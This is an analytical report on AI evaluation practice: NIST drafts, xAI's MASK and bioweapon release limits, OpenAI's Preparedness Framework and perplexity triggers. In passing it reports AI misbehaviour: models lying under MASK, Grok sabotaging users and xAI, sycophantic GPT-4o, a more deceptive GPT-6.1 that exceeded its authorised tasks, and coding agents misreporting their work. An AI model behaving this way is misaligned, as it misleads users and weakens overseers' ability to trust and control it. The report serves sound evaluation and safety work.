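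The comment period closed on March 31, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NIST's list of the centre's news doesn't include one, although it also seems to omit the January draft. NIST has since moved on to other methods. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes how to design an assessment around an organisation's own goals. A commentator on the framework warned in Corporate Compliance Insights that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". In November, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The trial with biology novices is a test of this kind.

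### Accuracy on the test and on similar questions

In February, NIST published a more technical report, AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes two things a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the much larger set of similar questions.

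Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of getting each of the first 50 right and a 50% chance on each of the rest. Its expected score is 70%. The margins of error, at 95% confidence, depend on what the score is meant to estimate:

| Runs per question | Accuracy on these questions | Accuracy on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.1 points | ±9.0 points |
| 10 | ±2.6 points | ±4.7 points |
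| 100 | ±0.8 points | ±4.0 points |

Repeating the test averages out random variation in the model's answers, but only more questions would reduce the variation that comes from which questions the test's writers happened to choose.

Two models can therefore score differently on a benchmark without clearly differing in ability. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same question. The new model gets 12 questions right that the old one gets wrong, and the reverse happens on nine. The new model is better by exactly three points on this test, but the margin of error for the difference on similar questions is about nine points, so the old model might be just as good.

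NIST compared the two measures using 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. The margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models could differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider set. A release standard should usually use generalized accuracy, since attackers won't confine themselves to the benchmark's questions. Accuracy on the benchmark's own questions is enough to check whether an update has changed a model's answers to a fixed list.

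The analysis also found that the question writers' difficulty ratings for science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A company that tries to balance easy and hard questions by human judgement may get a different mix from the one it intended.

Equal scores can also hide different patterns of failure. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and puzzles about logical arguments. The models were more likely to get a logic puzzle right on one attempt and wrong on the next than a table problem. On the table problems, more of the variation was between questions.

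### Changes that commenters wanted

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to measure this inconsistency in its own right. For example, two AI agents might both succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes the same 70 of 100 tasks, so engineers can find the other 30 and work on them. The second has a 70% chance on every task, so it will complete a given task five times in a row only 17% of the time.

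Researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only marginally. Agents often coped well when a tool failed but struggled when the same request was reworded.

The NIST draft treats the number of attempts as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to add tests with reworded instructions and simulated faults. They also wanted reports to cover the worst outcomes, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. They acknowledged that their findings were preliminary and came from a limited set of benchmarks. Faulty answer keys in one benchmark had marked correct answers as wrong, which made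 agents look overconfident.

The request for repeated runs makes sense for release checks. Five runs cost five times as much as one, but still little compared with a full evaluation. However, an ability can be dangerous without being reliable, and the second agent would score about 99.8% on pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five runs. Evaluators should therefore report both how often a model succeeds every time and how often it succeeds at least once.

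Civil rights groups were more concerned with what evaluators choose to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had tested whether language models steered homebuyers towards different houses by race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), it and 17 other organisations argued that even a well-run test can miss the harms that matter most if nobody included them in its objective. They asked NIST to:

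- add discrimination to the objectives for systems used in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice
- set higher standards for those fields, including results broken down by protected group
- support new benchmarks for them, since existing ones weren't designed to detect this kind of discrimination
- recommend human review, red teaming and field tests alongside automated scores
- say what an organisation should do when a test finds harm

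The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns on privacy, signed the letter. EPIC lists a letter with the same title among its comments.

NFHA's experience supports the request for human review. Its staff read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also worried that a company might withdraw the AI model that graded the answers. If a developer has to switch graders halfway through a series of tests, a change in the scores could come from the new grader instead of the model being tested.

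Several of the groups' requests would make steps mandatory, which doesn't fit a voluntary guide. But their last request identifies a gap that would matter if the guide became a release standard. A developer could follow every practice, find that its model discriminates or can hack, report this accurately and release the model anyway.

### The international network's guide

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the United States, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft. It mostly follows the draft's first two parts, on choosing and running tests, and does not cover how to interpret the results.

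The guidance also leaves out tests of AI agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies, along with studies of how much a model helps people. It excludes even automated refusal tests like those in China's standard. It mostly covers tests of what a model knows or can do when answering questions. These limits are reasonable for a first guide, but a release standard couldn't rely on the guidance to test for many of the most important faults.

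The guide's most useful advice is about drawing out a model's abilities. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another set they haven't looked at. Otherwise, they may find prompts that just happen to suit the test questions. The network suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

That split makes scores on small benchmarks much less precise. If a model scores 70% on a 200-question test, the margin of error for similar questions is about six points when all 200 questions count towards the final score, and about 13 points when only 50 do. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

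The guide also warns that automating a test can change what it measures, because evaluators may drift towards whatever software can grade easily. It suggests using automated tests as a baseline or a screening tool, with regular human review. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports similar advice from France's institute for evaluators with few resources. They should first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change the next step, then start with light tests to see whether they need more thorough ones. By that rule, a developer that would release its model whatever the score has little reason to run the test.

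After covering testing, AISI addressed development on October 12 in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of emerging challenges for organisations that build frontier models.

### Secret tests and public accountability

NIST and the network explain publicly how to run a test, while the White House has withheld details of its framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. On August 3, 2026, it said the framework was complete but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Participation is voluntary. The framework follows an executive order of June 2, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

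The public order calls for a classified benchmark of hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to selected partners. If the benchmark failed to detect a model's hacking abilities, the government wouldn't ask for this early access.

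Keeping the test tasks secret makes it harder for developers to train a model for the test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its developer has seen a fifth of them. If the developer trains the model to refuse just those tasks, its score falls to 48%, although it is still as capable on the others. Publishing the tasks could also give attackers ideas.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the benchmark, such as faulty tasks or an unsuitable threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on money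 from AI developers. However, they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

The government could keep the tasks secret and still publish much more about the test. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous data and details of successful attacks. NIST does something similar in a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that the agency had published answers to common questions about the programme, including which type of model it would test first.

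For the hacking benchmark, the government could publish the kinds of attack it covers, the number of tasks, the margin of error and how often it identified models already known to have the ability. The threshold is harder to publish, because developers could then aim for a score just below it. An outside reviewer with security clearance could examine the threshold without publishing it. Since developers can decline to take part, the government would also need to name the models it has tested so that customers know whether a new model is among them.

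## xAI's benchmark scores as release criteria

In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, published two benchmark score limits that its models had to stay under to be released, whereas the White House keeps the threshold for its hacking benchmark secret. xAI removed both limits in June 2026, after two of its models had exceeded one of them.

### The two limits

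xAI (2025) set the limits in its Risk Management Framework, dated August 20. To guard against malicious use, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a private set about biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. To guard against loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, it had to be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in MASK, a public test.

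METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies and notes that xAI and Magic, which builds coding models, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible, and OpenAI supplements its automated tests with expert investigation.

The first limit allows the same 5% answer rate as China's refusal test, but for questions that could help someone make a weapon. If a model answers 4.9% of such questions, an attacker who asks 20 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the model's responses are independent.

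### How MASK detects a lie

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the test in three steps. Testers first put the model in a situation where lying is to its advantage and record its answer. They then find out what it believes by asking in a separate, neutral setting. Finally, they compare the two.

Suppose the model is told that it works for a tourist office in Naples and must keep visitors from worrying. A visitor asks whether Vesuvius is extinct, and the model answers yes. In other conversations, without those instructions, it consistently answers that the volcano is active. MASK would count the first answer as a lie. If the model had consistently answered "extinct" in the other conversations too, the first answer would count as an honest mistake.

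The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so a model with unstable beliefs can meet the limit more easily. A model that has consistent beliefs on 90% of the questions and contradicts 60% of those beliefs scores 54% and fails. A model that has consistent beliefs on only 60% of the questions and contradicts 80% of those beliefs scores 48% and passes, even though it lies about a larger share of its beliefs. A model that evades every awkward question would score close to zero.

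### Lying on request and escaping control

Many of the lies that MASK counts are a kind of obedience. The model in the tourist office lies because someone told it to reassure visitors. That is a real fault, but loss of control happens when a model stops following instructions. A model could tell the truth about Vesuvius and still copy itself to another server. A model that told the same lie in both settings would also pass, because MASK would record the lie as its belief.

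Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", in which a model pursues harmful goals of its own. This may go a little too far, since a model that readily deceives people would be harder to supervise. But xAI's later results support his main point, because the same change may have improved the MASK score and made the model easier to misuse. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a much lower dishonesty rate than Grok 4's and suggests that better instruction-following may be the reason. xAI also attributes to better instruction-following a rise in the model's cooperation when the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, from 16% of test scenarios for Grok 4 to 32% for Grok 4.20.

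The card also includes tests more closely related to loss of control. In scenarios designed to elicit sabotage, Grok 4.20 acted against users 14% of the time and against xAI 4% of the time. xAI never published a limit for either rate.

### Grok's scores against the limits

xAI publishes test results in a model card for each major model. Seven of these cards give the following scores:

| Model | MASK dishonesty (limit: under 50%) | Harmful requests answered in a general test (no limit) | Restricted biology / chemistry questions answered (limit: under 5%) |
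|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | 0% | Not reported |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9%, over the limit | 0% | Not reported |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025, with reasoning | 47%, narrow pass | 0% | Not reported |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63%, over the limit | 0% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025, with reasoning | 49%, narrow pass | 7% | Filter missed 3% / 0% |
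| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46%, narrow pass | 5% | Filter missed 3% / 0% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27%, modified test | 0% | Not reported |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67%, regraded test | 1.1% | 2.1% / 3.3% |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.9%, regraded test | 0.9% | 0% / 0% |

The limits no longer applied to the last two models. The general test covers many kinds of crime, so Grok 4.1's score of 7% on it did not break the limit on biology and chemistry.

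MASK has 1,000 questions, so its margin of error is about three percentage points. Grok 4.1's 49% is too close to the limit to show whether the model's true rate is above or below it. A model with a true rate of 51% would pass about a quarter of the time.

The first four zeros in the general test are also less impressive than they look. xAI had translated the harmful requests into several languages, but its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) discloses that a settings error had limited earlier results to the English ones. As with the Equifax scan, the result was clean because the test skipped places where a fault might be.

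That card also gives the first figures that can be compared with the biology and chemistry limit, which are miss rates for a filter that screens users' questions before the model sees them. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions. When testers added text designed to fool it, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through. The framework didn't specify whether the 5% limit applied only to plain questions or also to attacks.

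### What a published number makes possible

A numeric limit published in advance is easy to check and hard to reinterpret after the result is in. xAI had set its limit at 50%, so anyone who read both documents could see that Grok Code Fast 1, at 71.9%, was over it. If xAI had made only a vague promise of honesty, it could have called that score acceptable for a coding model. The MASK questions are also public, unlike xAI's biology and chemistry questions, so outsiders with access to a model can run the test themselves.

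xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) six days after the framework. The company wrote that the score did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the framework made no exception for coding models.

The excuse is also weak because programmers need to know whether a coding agent really ran the tests it says it ran. xAI later built a test of this, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that 84% of the model's claims about its work were fully true. That was better than the two rivals tested, but a person relying on the model would still often be misled.

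The benchmark score revealed a breach of the limit but did not prevent the release. xAI wrote in its framework that the benefits of releasing a model might sometimes outweigh the risks "identified by a particular benchmark", but did not specify who would decide this or whether the company would have to announce the decision. The limit would have been harder to ignore if the framework had named a decision-maker and required xAI to publish any waiver.

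### Where the 50% came from

The framework gives no reason for either limit. xAI published it on the same day as Grok 4's card, when its main model already scored 43%. The company may have chosen a limit it knew the model could meet, though nothing in the documents proves this. Grok 4, the first model xAI measured against the limit, had been on sale since July, about six weeks earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that it had come out without a system card, the usual safety report.

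An arbitrary starting point can be acceptable if someone corrects it later. Google's 10% limit on unwanted warnings was somewhat arbitrary too, but Google could check it against developers' clicks. xAI had no comparable evidence that a model lying on 49% of the questions is safer to release than one lying on 51%.

### Training to a published test

As with the government's hacking benchmark, training a model on known questions can improve its score without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Suppose a model lies on 60% of MASK's 1,000 questions. If the company trained it to answer 300 of them truthfully, including 180 it had lied on, it would lie on 42% and pass.

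There is no public evidence that xAI trained on MASK's questions. Grok 4.1's results are evidence against it, because xAI trained that model to be honest and it still did worse than Grok 4. For Grok 4.20, the company used an AI judge to penalise deception and other bad behaviour, partly in environments built to provoke such behaviour. Any responsible developer would want to train deception out of a model, but if the training environments closely resemble the test, the improvement might not carry over to other situations.

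Small changes outside the model, such as added instructions, can matter as much as training. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a short instruction to be truthful cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without. xAI left this instruction out of its deployment and relied on developers to add it. If xAI had tested only with the instruction, it could have reported a comfortable pass for a version that many customers never used.

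The test also changed. xAI used a "modified version" of MASK for Grok 4.20 and MASK-Rectified for Grok 4.5. MASK-Rectified doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That correction is reasonable, because obvious role-play doesn't deceive anyone. But the reported rate of lying fell from 27% to 0.67% between the two models, and xAI didn't publish a score for either model on both versions, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in grading.

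A new test also needs a new limit. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 1.9%, nearly three times Grok 4.5's. Under the old 50% limit, the rate could rise 26-fold before a model failed. A trigger based on the change between successive models would have been more useful here.

A release standard that relies on a public benchmark should specify the version, the grading and the instructions given to the model. It should also require an outsider to write new questions of the same kind before each release. If a model lies on 20% of the public questions and 45% of the new ones, the company has probably trained it to do well on the public questions, perhaps unintentionally.

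### Antisemitic posts and sexualised images

On July 8, 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk responded that the bot had been "too eager to please" and that the problem would be fixed, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

The framework came out six weeks later, and neither of its limits would have caught those antisemitic posts. One limit applies to answers to chemistry questions. The other uses MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are hateful. If Musk's explanation was right, the closest test was the one for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. xAI measured sycophancy but set no limit on it. The rate rose from 7% in Grok 4 to between 19% and 23% in Grok 4.1, which xAI released anyway. Even a strict limit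 might not have helped, because the test only checks whether a user's wrong guess changes the model's answer to a factual question.

The second incident involved images. On January 14, 2026, California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI over "undressed, sexual AI images" (Common Sense Media, 2026). *Grok and @grok on X*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, advised parents not to let teenagers use the product and called xAI's response to safety concerns "dismissive". Three months later, Grok 4.20's card mentioned that the model could generate images through a separate tool, but included no test of what images people could get from that tool.

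xAI could fairly reply that its framework was about catastrophes. The August version focused on events that could kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and a standard for those doesn't have to cover offensive posts. But then meeting its limits tells the public nothing about the harms that Grok had actually caused.

xAI also argues that Grok's presence on X lets the public spot problems and the company fix them quickly. People did notice the antisemitic posts at once, but only after Grok had published them. Public scrutiny would help much less when someone privately asks for advice on growing a pathogen.

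### The limits disappear

xAI (2025) kept both limits when it revised the framework on December 30 to comply with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. From then on, releasing a model over either limit could have exposed the company to a penalty for breaking its own framework.

xAI (2026) removed both numbers, and any mention of MASK, from the version that took effect on June 30. The company now assigns each risk to a tier, using benchmarks it doesn't name, and makes "an overall judgment" on all the evidence. It must still find the risks acceptable before release. Grok 4.5's card, published two weeks later, describes the MASK result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

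Enforceable frameworks might encourage companies to retreat from specific promises in this way, though one company's revision isn't enough to establish the motive. The new version also borrows heavily from the EU code, which calls for broader assessments than two benchmarks can provide, and better judgement could well catch more than MASK did.

But outsiders can no longer check that judgement. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology. Human experts average about 22% on that test, according to xAI's earlier cards. Grok 4.6's card places the model below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge, but the published framework gives no numbers for those thresholds, so readers can't tell what score would have been too high.

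### xAI's grade in the AI Safety Index

xAI received an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It came seventh of nine companies, down from fourth place and a D in the previous edition.

Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades. xAI scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is 4.0.

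The index depends on judgement and on what companies disclose. One indicator is whether a company returned the institute's survey, which xAI didn't do this time. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so the index partly rewards agreement with a particular view of the risks. Scores near the bottom are so close that xAI's exact rank means little, but its distance from Anthropic's 2.66 is too large to be due to one or two indicators.

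xAI did comparatively well on its safety framework, with a D that put it fifth. The index's main criticism was that no procedure connected a breach of the limits to a decision about release, which made them "effectively non-binding". It didn't fault xAI for using numbers. It even recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Because the evidence closed on June 3, the experts were grading the framework that still had both limits.

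## OpenAI's automated evaluations and the failures they missed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses automated tests to flag models that may be dangerous, and a group of company leaders recommends what to do about them. xAI, by contrast, tied a release to one or two published scores. OpenAI's framework covers only a few extreme dangers. About ten days after publishing it, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

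### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

The framework, dated April 15, 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches Critical in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development.

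These thresholds describe what a model can do in the world, which no quick test can measure directly. OpenAI therefore uses "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure something related. Each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. Slower investigations called "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, check whether the automated results are right.

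The process before a release has four steps:

1. OpenAI runs the automated tests on every model the framework covers.
2. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders.
3. The group decides that the model has crossed a threshold, decides that it hasn't, or asks for a deep dive.
4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

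Suppose the indicative threshold on a biology test is 60%. If a new model scores 64%, the result prompts the group to decide whether to respond, but no safeguards follow automatically. The group might recommend safeguards at once or ask for a laboratory study first. If the model scores 55%, the group can recommend taking no further action.

OpenAI automates evaluations for speed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A month-long laboratory study can't precede every release if releases are a few weeks apart.

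Deep dives are supposed to check the automated tests, but the errors they can catch depend on which models get one. Suppose OpenAI tests 12 models in a year and three reach an indicative threshold. Deep dives on those three can expose false alarms, but only a deep dive on one of the other nine could reveal a dangerous ability that the tests missed. If one of the nine has such an ability, a single deep dive on a randomly chosen model from that group has an 11% chance of finding it. In the framework, OpenAI commits to "periodic" deep dives but doesn't specify how many should go to models with low scores.

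The rules on which models to test have a similar gap. The framework covers every frontier model, but it covers small updates only if their abilities have increased significantly and unexpectedly. The company needs some test to notice such an increase.

### Low scores and safety margins

In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new framework clearer than the old one but still too vague to commit OpenAI to much. He pointed out that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to make a weapon or enabling all of them. The framework also includes no details of the tests and doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

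OpenAI tries to draw out a model's full ability by testing a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. Stein-Perlman's most useful objection is that such tests are meant to establish an upper bound, which requires a safety margin. If the threshold is 60% and better prompting could plausibly add ten points, a model that scores 55% should count as having crossed it.

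OpenAI has since moved towards this view. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code, calls for "appropriate safety margins". It also reports that the company has treated some models as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence that they did, because it couldn't rule this out. It adds that some tests can help show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but can't show that it has one. A biology quiz like the one that could clear GPT-3 is such a test.

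OpenAI hasn't published the size of the margins, so outsiders can't tell how close to a threshold a model is allowed to come. The company's leaders still make the final decision, and outside evaluators take part only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised poor ideas and endorsed their doubts and anger. By April 27, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

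The company published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, appeared on April 29 and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on May 2 and was much more candid about the testing. It described the evidence OpenAI had before the release:

| Evidence | Result | What it could reveal about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good | Very little, because no release test measured it |
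| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update | Little, because people often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | A warning, though nobody identified flattery as the problem |

The quantitative results were good, but testers were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

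The Preparedness Framework could not have prevented this failure, since flattery isn't one of the dangers it tracks. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but hadn't made their work part of the release process.

### Whether a cheap test would have caught it

An automated test for sycophancy probably would have caught the problem if it had measured the right kind of flattery. Anthropic researchers had published such tests in 2023, including one of whether a model judged a text more favorably when the user claimed to like it. OpenAI could have given the old and new models 300 business plans, each presented once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the old model was more favorable to the user's own plan in 10% of cases and the new one in 25%, the difference would far exceed the margin of error of about six points.

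A test like xAI's, which uses only factual questions, might have missed the problem, because a model can answer those correctly and still tell someone that a terrible business plan is brilliant. Short tests might also miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

The user trial was weak evidence for a different reason. It measured whether users were pleased with a model that OpenAI had partly trained to please them. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

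A hypothetical example shows how experts' vague unease about an update could be far more informative than a precise user trial. Suppose 10% of updates are too flattering, and users like 90% of those and 80% of the sound ones. A good trial result then raises the probability that an update is too flattering from 10% to only 11%. Suppose also that experts feel uneasy about half of the flattering updates and a tenth of the sound ones. If the two kinds of evidence err independently, the experts' unease raises the probability further, to about 38%.

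OpenAI probably overrode the complaint because "slightly off" has no size or known error rate, which makes it harder to weigh than a difference between two percentages. Delaying a popular update because of it would also have been hard to justify to colleagues. OpenAI could make such doubts easier to weigh by recording them before each release and later checking how often they were right.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that testers' judgement about a model's behaviour could be enough to block a launch, even when user trials look good. The second change matters more because the next unexpected fault may also be one that no test measures.

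The GPT-5 system card, published that August, reported that GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 on the new automated test for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-4o had scored 0.145, so the score fell by 64%. This roughly matched early measurements of real conversations, in which sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The match is encouraging, but it is a single comparison by the company that built both the model and the test.

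### Astra and the release that OpenAI cancelled

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of any model at the Critical level, the highest threshold, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical level for hacking.

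On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. The two-step process worked in one respect, since an early warning led to more testing and then to a decision. But OpenAI had set the trigger more than a year before it worked out the response. A standard should set the trigger and the response together, because a company with a finished model has a strong interest in choosing a response that demands little of it.

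It was also unclear who would do this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

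This time, OpenAI let bad results stop a commercially important release. It had no test for the fault in GPT-4o, but it tested GPT-6.1 directly for deception and unauthorised actions. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can lead a company to hold back a model, though it can't show how many faults those tests miss.

"More deceptive" and "fell short" are too vague for an outsider to judge the decision. That would require knowing which tests the model failed, by how much, and whether OpenAI had set the pass marks beforehand. The same information would help explain how GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released in November, passed. OpenAI might have corrected the underlying fault, or trained the model on situations too similar to the tests. Scores for both models on the same unchanged tests, and on a second set that the training team had never seen, would help distinguish between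 these explanations.

OpenAI has added other requirements besides the tests. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November, describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow releases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers also prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI treats that standard as a long-term goal that it can't yet meet.

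### Perplexity as a shared limit

Reviews and alignment tests differ from company to company. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that all developers could share: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It would serve as a trigger, with developers agreeing on how to evaluate models that reach a new level of perplexity. It would also be part of a gate on development, since developers would promise not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

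A language model reads text as tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its score is:

> log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. Lower is better for both. Suppose the text is a line of code, `average = total / count`, and we score the last three tokens:

| Actual next token | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
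|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| `/` | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| `count` | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Perplexity | 1.84 | 1.55 |

Model B predicted the line better. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. At that level, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct tokens is about one half.

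The measure has advantages as a trigger. It takes few resources to calculate, and developers can calculate it before the later stages of training. A model's refusals don't affect it. It also reflects gains from more efficient training, which a limit on computing power would not.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), uses scores that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models would have taken about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on safeguards after the trigger goes off.

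### The same ability, different scores

Companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, so that the sum of −ln p over the whole passage is 104 for both. One splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170:

| | Model with longer tokens | Model with shorter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 130 | 170 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.61 |
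| Score per character | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The second model would exceed a limit of 0.70 per token and the first would not, even though they are equally good. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that a per-token limit would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy and that nobody had proposed a specific rule yet. The adjustment is easy, since dividing by characters removes the problem in the example.

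The choice of text is harder to settle. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which would probably be less familiar to another company's models. Ordinary prose would produce different numbers again. A shared limit would need a long text that no participant had trained on, and someone would have to keep it secret and replace it periodically. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the recent trend comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

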